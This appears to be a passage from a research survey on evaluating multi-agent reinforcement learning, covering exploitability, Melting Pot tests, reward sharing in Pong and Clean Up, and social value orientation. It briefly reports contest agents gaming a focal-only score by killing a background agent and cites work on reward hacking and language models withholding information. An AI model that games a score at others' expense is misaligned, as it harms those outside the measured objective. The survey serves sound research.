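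Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through the whole game, which is impossible for large games. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) cites a form of poker with about $10^{160}$ decision points. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly for small poker games, and for larger ones it trains a new opponent against the frozen policy. This gives a lower bound, because a better opponent might find a weakness that this one missed. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the best opponent from an existing set of bots found on average only about 75 percent of the exploitability that a specially trained opponent found.

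A policy that nobody can exploit may still be poor at exploiting others. Choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability guarantees an average return of zero, but it earns zero even against someone who always chooses rock. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* therefore measures both exploitability and the average return against the whole set of bots.

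Outside competitive games, an outcome can have a low NashConv and still be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, two cooperators get 2 each, but either could gain 1 by defecting alone, so NashConv is 2. If both defect, they get nothing, but neither can gain by changing alone, so NashConv is 0. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) offers twenty mixed-motive games whose equilibria researchers can calculate and use as reference points. Those equilibria show which outcomes are stable, but not how good they are for the agents.

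### Counting what agents do

Researchers can compare counts of behavior directly across reward structures because the counts aren't calculated from the payoffs. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained two agents to play the video game Pong under several reward schemes and counted how often the ball bounced between the paddles before someone scored. Agents that move at random almost never hit the ball, but a long rally could come from either partners keeping the ball in play or skilled rivals struggling to score against each other.

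Guo and colleagues chose a count for each environment in SocialJax, such as the number of river tiles cleaned in Clean Up. In their versions of Commons Harvest, they count the apples left on the map, because agents that show restraint leave more to grow back. In the open version, selfish agents left about 1 apple, agents with a common reward about 24, and agents trained to be fully altruistic about 38. But the count would be highest if no agent ate anything, and the altruistic agents had a collective return of 255, compared with 420 under the common reward. They avoided picking apples so that others could have them, and many apples went to waste.

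### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

All these scores can flatter agents that have only ever met the partners they trained with. Two drivers who learn together might agree to drive on the left and do perfectly, then crash on their first day in a country that drives on the right. To test for this, researchers pair agents with held-out partners, whom they never met in training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a set of such tests, which work as follows:

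1. Researchers pick an environment, called a substrate, which consists of the map, the objects and the rules. They train a group of agents there, the focal population, with any method they like.
2. The designers of the test separately prepare a background population of bots. They train the bots with special rewards to behave in chosen ways, and sometimes combine these behaviors with simple scripts. One bot in Clean Up cleans only when others are cleaning.
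3. The designers put agents from both populations into the same environment. This combination is a test scenario. The focal agents may be a majority who receive a few visitors, or they may be the visitors.
4. The agents play without any further training. Their score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

Leibo and colleagues explain the different mixes using the example of a self-driving car maker, who can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Another type of scenario fills every place with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Some groups that did well in training failed this test because each member had learned a special role and relied on others to do the rest.

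The score leaves out the background agents partly because the tests cover many kinds of game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) points out that the total return of all players is always zero in a zero-sum game, so it can't distinguish good players from bad ones.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in 21 game environments and tested them in over 80 scenarios. In Stag Hunt and another coordination game, two types of agent trained on the group's average return did about as well in training as their selfish versions. With unfamiliar partners, the agents trained on average return scored closer to an agent that moved at random, because they had only learned to cooperate and bots that defected exploited them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only agents trained on the average return did significantly better than random.

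The ranking also depends on whose return counts. Agents trained on the average return did worse overall than selfish ones on the main score, which leaves out the background agents' returns. But Leibo and colleagues found that the background agents' returns were higher on average when they were with agents trained on the average return.

Melting Pot 2.0 expanded the tests to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Reward scales differ widely between substrates, so Agapiou and colleagues rescale the scores in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The agents compared include one that acts at random and one trained directly on the test scenario. The rescaled scores can be misleading. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best because,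 unlike the trained agents, it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest to build agents for four Melting Pot environments, including Clean Up and a game about claiming territory. Over 600 people entered. Teams first developed their agents on 22 public scenarios, then had ten days to test and adjust them on 12 hidden scenarios. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier entries, and the organizers ran them on all 51 hidden scenarios. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best previously published baseline.

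The winning entry consisted entirely of hand-written rules for each environment, including rules for telling focal agents from background ones. The highest-scoring teams often left the background agents with poor returns, and the problem was worst for hand-written entries. In one video, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

The organizers wanted agents that could achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But the score counted only focal returns, so killing a stranger for its land carried no penalty. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that they should have used several measures of welfare. They also regret averaging over the four environments, because the top two teams won by doing very well in a few and badly in the rest. Hidden partners kept teams from memorizing their opponents but not from optimizing for a flawed score. *Evaluating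 Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a successor contest that used agents built on language models.

### SocialJax and faster experiments

Comparing reward structures takes many training runs, and Melting Pot is slow. SocialJax has nine environments, mostly adapted from Melting Pot, and can run thousands of copies of them in parallel on a graphics processor. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of Coins take less than 3 hours in SocialJax, compared with about 150 hours in Melting Pot with a common training library on the same machine.

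Guo and colleagues trained agents at several levels of reward sharing and scored each in the task's original rewards. In Clean Up, selfish agents had a collective return of zero, while agents with a common reward had 970. The highest return, 1,780, came when each agent gave another agent's reward half the weight of its own. They suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for agents to learn which of their actions helped.

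These returns come from agents that trained together, so they don't show how the agents would treat others they hadn't trained with. Guo and colleagues came closer to testing this by mixing agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their own rewards. They plotted the average payoff of each type against the number of cooperators in a Schelling diagram, which shows when an agent gets more reward by defecting. In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, and once enough do, an agent gets more reward by defecting. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a single defector severely reduces everyone else's returns by taking the last apples in a patch. Guo and colleagues used these mixtures to confirm that the environments are social dilemmas, not to rank learning methods.

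### Finding out which agent caused an outcome

A low return for one agent doesn't show that another agent caused it, because a cramped map could also lower returns. To measure one agent's effect on the others, researchers can run the same environment twice with the same other agents, changing only that agent's policy from a reference policy to the one being studied. The difference in the others' returns is the effect of that change. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use this design to measure how an assistant affects a bystander's control over what happens, with an assistant that acts at random as the reference.

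Whether an assistant has harmed someone depends on the baseline used for comparison, as measures of influence do. Suppose a box traps someone in a corner and an assistant never moves it. The assistant has done no harm compared with one that does nothing, but it has done harm compared with one that moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the person.

Chance events complicate the comparison further. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a room that a person has a 10 percent chance of entering. An agent should leave the person alone if they come in, and avoid breaking a vase if they don't. Averaging over both cases hides the difference between these two requirements, so the comparison should use runs in which the same chance events happen.

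Yang and colleagues also keep the other agents' policies fixed, which isolates the assistant's effect but leaves out how people adapt. Someone who kept finding the corridor blocked would eventually take another route or complain.

When an outcome depends on an exchange between agents, researchers can instead automate one side of it. Suppose a report is late because one colleague lacked figures that another had. The first may never have asked for them, or the second may never have sent them. If a program makes every request on time, any remaining delay in getting the figures comes from the sender. If a program answers every request, the remaining delay comes from the person who has to ask for the figures and finish the report. Automating both sides shows how fast the work could go. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) applies this method to groups of language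 models that need information from one another.

Automation also changes the remaining agent's situation, for example by filling its inbox with far more requests than colleagues would send. One model that Yadav and colleagues tested completed 50 percent of the achievable tasks when it both made and answered the requests, but only 17 percent when the system made them. The lower figure shows that the model often failed to send information under those conditions, but not how much of the shortfall in the first setup came from withholding, or why the model withheld anything.

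## Experiments that keep the task and change the payoffs

To find out how rewards affect behavior, researchers can change only the rewards and keep the map, the rules and the learning method the same. If the agents then behave differently, the cause is either the rewards or chance, because two training runs with identical settings can also end differently. Running each setting several times helps to distinguish the effect of the rewards from chance.

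Even when the task stays the same, changing the rewards can affect both which behavior earns the most reward and how easily an agent can discover what is rewarded. An employee with a firm-wide bonus has a reason to help the whole firm, but may never find out which of her habits made the bonus larger.

### A sliding reward in Pong

Ardi Tampuu, Tambet Matiisen and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other one misses. A player always lost 1 for missing the ball, while the reward for scoring, ρ, took nine values from +1 to −1. At ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum, like ordinary Pong. At ρ = −1 both players lose 1 whenever either misses, so they have a common reward. If the original task counts only missed balls, the weight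 on others is λ = −ρ, and at ρ = 0 a player's reward doesn't depend on the other's misses.

Each paddle had its own deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network. The two networks learned independently, directly from the screen image. Each could move its paddle up or down, keep it still, or press "fire" to serve the ball after a point. Training lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 steps each. Each trained pair then played ten games, and Tampuu and colleagues counted how often the ball hit a paddle before someone missed, how often it hit a wall on its way across, and how many steps passed before a serve.

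| ρ | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Steps before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

The longest rallies came when both players moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball straight across, which they could keep doing almost indefinitely. The edge helps because a random move can push a paddle in only one direction, and the player corrects it on the next step. The players didn't manage this in every exchange, so some points at ρ = −1 were very long and others were short, which explains the wide spread. That spread covers only ten test games by one trained pair. Tampuu and colleagues don't report training several pairs at each value of ρ, so another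 pair might have learned this strategy at −0.5, or not at all.

Rallies were shortest at ρ = 0, even though the players' interests conflict more at ρ = 1, where they are outright rivals. Tampuu and colleagues don't explain this, but the payoffs may explain it. Partners gain by sending each other easy balls. Rivals gain nothing from a long rally as such, but the difference between winning and losing a point is 2 for them and only 1 for players at ρ = 0. A larger difference gives a learner a clearer signal about which moves were good, and two rivals who both become good at returning the ball will have long rallies. Players at ρ = 0 have a weaker signal and no reason to send easy balls. The wall bounces fit this account, because the ball came off the walls almost as often at ρ = 0 as between rivals, and almost never between partners.

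Only the player who has just scored can serve, and when ρ is zero or negative, a rally can't earn either player a positive reward. The best strategy is therefore not to serve, and the players learned this. In the test games, 1 percent of actions were random and "fire", which serves the ball, was one of four actions, so a player that never chooses to serve will do it by accident about once in 400 steps. The serving times at ρ = 0 and below are mostly close to that figure. Scoring also lets a player at ρ = 0 hold on to the ball, and it can't lose a point while it does, so even a player that puts no weight on the other's reward benefits slightly when the other misses.

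This makes it harder to say what counts as cooperation. When both players are penalised for either one's miss, they can cooperate by keeping the ball in play or by delaying the serve. Players at ρ = −1 did some of each. But players at ρ = 0 also stalled, though they had no reward in common. They stalled because playing could only lose them reward, which depends on the size of the rewards rather than on how the two players' rewards are related. Lowering ρ aligns the players' rewards, but it also reduces their combined reward per point, from 0 at ρ = 1 to −2 at ρ = −1. If both players had instead earned 1 for every hit, their rewards would have been just as aligned, and they would have had good reason to serve quickly.

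Rally length is no better as a general measure of cooperation. Tampuu and colleagues mention another shared reward, given to both players each time the ball goes out, but they did not test it because they expected nothing interesting from it. Partners with that reward should miss on purpose, so the most cooperative pair would have the shortest rallies.

The experiment shows that the same two networks can learn to be rivals or partners when only the payoffs change. It gives weaker evidence about the value of ρ at which the change happens, because the networks overestimated their future rewards. For equally matched rivals, they predicted about 0.5 in most situations, when the correct value was about zero. Tampuu and colleagues suspect that with better estimates, clear cooperation would appear at higher values of ρ. In the 2017 journal version, they add that agents learned more robust strategies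 by playing against another learner than against a fixed program.

### Sharing apples in Clean Up

Unlike Pong, where two players do the same job, Clean Up requires a larger group to divide two jobs among its members. Half of the map is an orchard, and the other half is a river where waste builds up until agents remove it with a cleaning beam. Picking an apple earns a reward of 1 and cleaning earns nothing, so each agent would rather leave the cleaning to someone else.

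Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, put six agents into this game in three teams of two. In their version, no apples grow while waste covers 40 percent of the river or more, and each spot in the orchard has a 5 percent chance per step of growing an apple once the river is completely clean. Each agent learned from a mixture of its own reward, its team's average reward and the average reward of all six:

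$$R_i = \psi\, r_i + \phi\, \bar{r}_{\text{team}} + \omega\, \bar{r}_{\text{all}}$$

The weights ψ, φ and ω add up to 1, and Radke and colleagues call them the agent's credo. They tried all 21 combinations in steps of 0.2 and trained eight groups of six agents on each, with every agent in a group sharing the same credo.

Selfish agents did worst. Agents that shared all their rewards did much better, averaging a reward of 230.3 each. But the average was about a third higher, at 305.5, when 20 percent of the weight was on an agent's own reward and 80 percent on everyone's.

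This is surprising because under full sharing, every agent's objective is the group's average reward. The best behavior for the group is then also best for each agent, and no other credo can have a better optimum. The agents had nothing to gain by holding back, so the shortfall must come from how they learned.

In the fully sharing group, four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples. The two pickers collected over 700 apples each, and the cleaners' share of these was enough that they never learned to pick. When the agents kept some of their own reward, two cleaned and four picked, and the four pickers collected about 600 apples each. Two cleaners were enough to keep the orchard growing, so the other two cleaners in the fully sharing group added little.

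Radke and colleagues took these details from one trial for each credo, chosen because it showed the most common behavior. The figures are not quite consistent, since four pickers with 600 apples each would make the average 400, not 305.5. The details are better evidence of how the groups divided the work than of how many apples a typical group picked.

It helps to work out how much one apple is worth to each agent:

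| Credo | Worth to the picker | Worth to its teammate | Worth to each other agent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's reward only | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 own, 0.8 everyone's | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 own, 0.8 team's | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| Own reward only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Lowest of all |

Under full sharing, an agent gets a reward of 0.17 for each apple, no matter which agent picked it. If it keeps 20 percent of the weight for itself, an apple it picks gives it two and a half times as much reward as one picked by another agent. This difference lets it learn that picking apples is useful, while an agent that cleans still gets some reward for every apple the others pick.

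*Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments* describes this difficulty as the multi-agent credit assignment problem, in which every agent must work out its own contribution from the team's reward. A little self-interest makes this easier. Suppose six agents pick apples equally often and independently of one another. Under full sharing, an agent's own picking accounts for one sixth of the variation in its reward, and the rest is noise from the other five. With 20 percent of the weight on its own reward, that share rises to five ninths.

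Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, explain why larger groups make this worse. An apple shared among $N$ agents gives each a reward of only $1/N$, but the group picks apples more often. If each agent has a probability $p$ of picking an apple at any step, the chance that at least one of them does is $1 - (1-p)^N$. (The paper prints $1 - p^N$ by mistake, but that also rises with $N$.) With $p$ = 0.05, a lone agent gets a reward of 1 at 5 percent of steps, while each of six sharing agents gets a reward at about 26 percent of steps, usually of 0.17. As the group grows, rewards become small and frequent and hardly depend on what any one agent does. In preliminary runs, Radke and Tilbury let agents adjust their own credo from time to time, and agents that began with a poor one moved toward better ones.

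Sharing with a single teammate also worked well. Four of the five best credos put most of the weight on the team, including one that put all of it there. In the trial that Radke and colleagues describe, two of the three teams had one member clean and the other pick, while both members of the third team picked. The third team took advantage of the others' cleaning, but the whole group did nearly as well as the best group. With 40 percent of the weight on their own reward instead of 20, the agents cleaned less and the average fell from 299.4 to 249.8.

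The best of 21 settings will usually look better than it is, because at least one setting is likely to have been lucky. Here the best settings form a pattern instead of being scattered among poor ones, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The result on equality needs more caution. Radke and colleagues found that the best credos shared rewards quite evenly, but they measured equality after rewards were shared, so a group that shares everything is perfectly equal by definition.

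Learning can also make agents more cooperative than their payoffs justify. Radke and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 25 agents in five teams met in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma and could see which team the other belonged to. When the agents were rewarded only through their team's reward, cooperating with an outsider reduced that reward and gave the team nothing in return. Yet when cooperating took 1 from an agent and gave its partner 5, almost all of them learned to cooperate with outsiders as well as teammates. Radke and colleagues suggest that good experiences with teammates strengthened cooperation in general, and that sharing made rewards less variable. If that's right, the agents cooperated with outsiders because they learned imperfectly, and a better learner with the same payoffs would have defected.

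### How general the benefit of self-interest is

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) put six agents on a network of nine cells. Two scripted characters, Good and Evil, moved around leaving positive and negative rewards respectively, and the agents collected whatever rewards they stepped on. Three of the agents learned by Q-learning or close relatives of it. The others were an "oracle" that knew where Good would go next, a follower that moved toward Good when it was nearby, and an agent that moved at random.

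In one version each agent kept what it collected, and in the other every agent received the average. With all six agents present, the learners did no better than the random agent in either version. They kept a separate estimate for every combination of positions they saw, and with so many agents there were too many combinations to learn. Averaging made a difference only in smaller groups. When the three learners shared the network with the random agent, they did worse with averaged rewards than with their own, because the random agent's luck affected everyone's reward. When the random agent was absent and the learners had ten times as long to learn, averaging helped slightly.

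Whether averaging rewards helps or hurts learning depends on which agents are included in the average. The result also partly reflects the learners used at the time, which could not treat similar situations alike. Neural networks can, so a larger group does not overwhelm them as quickly.

The SocialJax experiments of Guo and colleagues cover more games, nine in total. The table shows the collective return in five of them at different reward weights. The weight is how much each of the other agents' rewards counts relative to an agent's own, so 0 is selfish and 1 is a common reward.

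| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The Clean Up results replicate the finding of Radke and colleagues, with a different implementation and different group scores. Their best credo, 0.2 and 0.8, gives every other agent 0.4 times the weight an agent gives itself, which is close to the 0.5 that did best here. Willis and colleagues also got their highest average in Clean Up at 0.5, using seven agents and the Melting Pot version of the game. But they trained only five groups per setting, and the groups that shared more did not score significantly worse.

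The other games show that this is not a general rule. In Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or gold together, some sharing helps a great deal and the exact amount hardly matters. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when one agent gives them to another, and any self-interest sharply reduces the return. Full sharing is also best in the open version of Commons Harvest. The games may differ because Clean Up requires agents to do different jobs, so each has to learn what its own work is worth. In Commons Harvest, every agent mainly has to resist taking the last apple, and a personal reward for apples makes that harder.

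When Guo and colleagues used social value orientation instead, the most altruistic setting did best in all nine games. In Clean Up it reached 1,411, compared with 970 for the common reward. The apparent contradiction comes from their formula, which always gives the agent its own reward in full and then subtracts a penalty for missing its target balance with the others' rewards. Even the "altruistic" agent therefore gets direct feedback on what its own actions earned, which matters for learning but which a reward scheme's label can obscure.

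Willis and colleagues found that agents with a common reward can still perform poorly. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that effectively shared all their reward collected less than a single agent had collected alone. They would all have been better off if one had harvested while the other six stood in an empty corner, and nothing in their payoffs discouraged this. Sharing rewards also made the results slightly worse in Externality Mushrooms. That game is not a social dilemma, so sharing could not improve the agents' incentives, and it probably made the best behavior harder to learn.

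Sharing rewards helped agents in Clean Up specialize. Before sharing began, three agents in one recorded group cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples had stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned all the time and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples.

The best weight also depends on the measure used to choose it. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes two searches for good weights in Clean Up at several group sizes, one using collective return and the other using Nash welfare, a score based on the product of the agents' returns. Where the two scores led to different weights, those chosen by Nash welfare often gave returns that were slightly lower on average but varied much less between training runs. Someone who can train only one group might well prefer those weights.

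### A friend, a foe and a coin toss

All these experiments change what an agent wants. Another way to study cooperative, neutral and competitive situations is to leave the agent's own reward alone and change whether someone else is trying to help it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, includes one like this called "friend or foe". An agent enters a room with two boxes and has to choose one, but only one contains a reward.

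There are three kinds of room. In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the predicted box. In the red room, a foe makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose. In the white room, the reward goes in a random box. Both the friend and the foe give more weight to recent choices, so they can adjust if the agent changes its habits.

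The best behavior is different in each room, because being predictable helps an agent with the friend and hurts it with the foe. Suppose the reward in the white room is equally likely to be in either box. An agent that always opens the left box will then find the reward almost every time with the friend, almost never with the foe, and half the time in the white room. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin will find it about half the time in all three.

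Leike and colleagues trained two deep learning methods separately in each room for a million steps. Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, estimates the value of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. A2C learns a probability for each action, so it can learn to act randomly. Both did well in the friend's room. A2C also came close to the best possible result in the other two rooms, and Rainbow did well in the white room on most runs.

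With the foe, Rainbow learned to walk up into a wall and keep bumping into it until a random exploratory move sent it left or right. This made its choice unpredictable and worked quite well while random moves were common. But the training schedule gradually reduced them to 1 percent, and the agent then spent most of its time at the wall. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) reports that a simpler independent Q-learner also falls short of the best result when an adaptive opponent controls the rewards.

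Both methods were tested with the same rooms and rewards, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the way an agent learns can determine how it copes with an opponent. The published averages are somewhat flattering, because Leike and colleagues removed the worst quarter of the runs. The agents also trained separately in each room, so they never had to work out whom they were dealing with. Because the friend and the foe are fixed programs that receive no reward, the experiment shows how an agent adapts to help and hostility, but not which payoffs would make another agent helpful or hostile.

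In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao repeated the test with four language models from 2025. The models received a text picture of the room and a list of possible moves, but no explanation of the task or training on it. Their average scores ranged from 22.29 for GPT-4.1-mini to 38.36 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, out of a maximum that Çağatan and Zhao put at about 40. The paper reports one score per model for all the rooms together. A high score shows that the model usually found the reward, but a middling score could mean that it did badly only against the foe or that it made some mistakes in every room.

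## Experiments with self-interested learners in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, unlike in the friend-or-foe rooms, both agents learn from their own rewards, and each can gain at the other's expense. The behavior they learn depends partly on how much reward they get from aggression or restraint, and partly on which of the two is easier to learn.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built two gridworld games to study social dilemmas. In Gathering, two agents pick apples worth 1 each, and a picked apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. The agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits is removed from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward and helps only because that agent can't pick apples while it is out.

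Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. In each setting they trained two independent learners, each with its own deep Q-network, for 40 million steps. They measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in the game. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or when tagging removed a rival for longer. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing by removing the other.

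In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a single prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward. The reward is higher if both are there, because together they can protect the carcass from scavengers. Leibo and colleagues varied this group bonus and the capture radius, and the wolves made more joint captures when either was larger. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together. In other cases, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it.

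In both games, the agents placed no weight on each other's rewards (λ = 0). Their behavior still ranged from peaceful to aggressive and from solitary to cooperative, depending on what the environment rewarded.

### Turning learned policies into a payoff matrix

Cooperation in Gathering is a pattern of behavior over a thousand steps rather than a single move, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so Leibo and colleagues had to decide which policies counted as cooperation. They took policies from the most peaceful settings as cooperators and those from the most aggressive settings as defectors. They then drew a policy for each player, ran an episode and entered the two returns in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, repeating this until the averages settled.

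The table has four payoffs. *R* is what each player gets if both cooperate, and *P* is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The game is a social dilemma if *R* is greater than both *P* and *S*, 2*R* is greater than *T* + *S*, and the players have a reason to defect. That reason can be greed (*T* > *R*), fear (*P* > *S*) or both. A prisoner's dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed and Stag Hunt has only fear.

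Most of the Gathering settings that met these conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to have all the apples to oneself. Fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, depending on the settings.

The cooperators in the Gathering table came from settings where tagging gained them little, so they hadn't learned to resist the temptation to tag. The table therefore shows what a player would earn by choosing between two finished policies. A real learner has to discover those policies first, and one can be much harder to learn than the other, which a payoff matrix can't show. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.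 In each game, the larger network made the harder behavior easier to learn. In Gathering that was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples, and in Wolfpack it was hunting together rather than alone.

### Why patience can lead to either cooperation or aggression

Agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games. In Gathering, the benefit of tagging comes later, so patience favors tagging rather than cooperation, contrary to what people often expect. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to aim the beam and gets two extra apples 20 steps later. The extra apples are worth 1.64 apples now at γ = 0.99 but only 0.24 at γ = 0.9, so only the more patient agent gains by tagging. Leibo and colleagues give a similar explanation for Gathering but none for Wolfpack.

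Patience has the opposite effect when defection leads to later losses. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, study Q-learners that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with cost $c$ and benefit $b$. Each player can see what both did in the previous round. One stable outcome is for both to play "win-stay, lose-shift", which means cooperating after rounds in which they made the same choice and defecting after rounds in which they made different ones. A player that defects once saves $c$ immediately. Both then defect in the next round, which costs the player $b - c$, and after that they return to cooperation. Defecting is therefore a bad idea if

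$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}$$

With a cooperation cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 to the other player, win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. A strategy that never forgives a defection needs only γ > 1/3, but cooperation under it breaks down easily because learners sometimes defect to explore. In simulations, the learners reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift.

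Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is not a stable outcome for these learners. If your partner plays tit-for-tat, your best response is to always cooperate when γ is above $c/b$ and to always defect when it is below. You gain nothing by copying your partner in either case.

Geng and colleagues also derive a limit on group size. In their group game, $k$ players can each pay a cost, which the game multiplies by a factor and divides equally among all of them. The factor is $r_A$ while the shared environment is healthy and falls to $r_B$ when it is degraded, which becomes more likely with each defector. Cooperating in both conditions is stable only if

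$$k < r_A + \gamma\,(r_A - r_B)$$

With factors of 4 and 2, a group of five can cooperate if γ is above 1/2, but a group of six can't cooperate however patient its members are.

### Social value orientation

Designers can also change what the agents want. Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, uses an angle to describe how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents such preferences. They first calculate the angle that describes the current division of rewards,

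$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. The agent then learns from

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\right|$$

where $\theta_i^{\text{SVO}}$ is its target angle and $w$ is the weight of the penalty for missing it. At a target of 0°, the agent wants all the reward for itself. At 45° it wants as much as the others get on average, and at 90° it wants everything to go to them. If it earns 3 while the others average 1, the angle is about 18°, so an agent with a target of 45° pays a penalty for a gap of 27°.

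*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler version, $r_i\cos\theta + \bar{r}_{-i}\sin\theta$. Dividing by $\cos\theta$ gives the usual objective with λ = tan θ, so 45° corresponds to λ = 1 and 75° to about 3.7. McKee and colleagues' formula can't be converted this way, because it depends on a ratio of rewards. Even an agent with a target of 0° is slightly competitive under their formula, because it is penalised when others earn something.

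McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played Clean Up and HarvestPatch five at a time. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples never recovers once an agent takes its last apple. In some populations all the agents had the same target angle, while in others the angles varied around an average.

| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: return | Clean Up: equality |
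|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The fully altruistic populations had high collective returns but shared them very unevenly. Some agents had to eat the apples even though every agent wanted the others to have them, so most did the unselfish work while a few specialized in collecting the reward. The mixed populations with an average of 75° shared their returns much more equally, and in Clean Up they also had by far the highest return.

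McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average angle. They trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. The only average common to the uniform and mixed populations is 45°, where mixing the angles made little difference to returns. Among mixed populations with a high average angle, those with a wider spread of angles had a higher median return in HarvestPatch, but Clean Up showed no significant effect of this kind. The results are better evidence that strong but incomplete concern for others helps than that diversity does.

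A fixed orientation also doesn't protect an agent from exploiters. An agent with a high target angle favors outcomes in which the others do well, even if they never reciprocate, so defectors could exploit it, as they exploited the agents trained on average return in Melting Pot.

### Judging another agent's reward by one's own

Social value orientation requires each agent to know the others' rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* instead learn to predict their own rewards, then use those predictions to estimate others' rewards from what they see them do. For example, an agent that has been rewarded for eating apples assumes that another agent receives the same reward for eating them.

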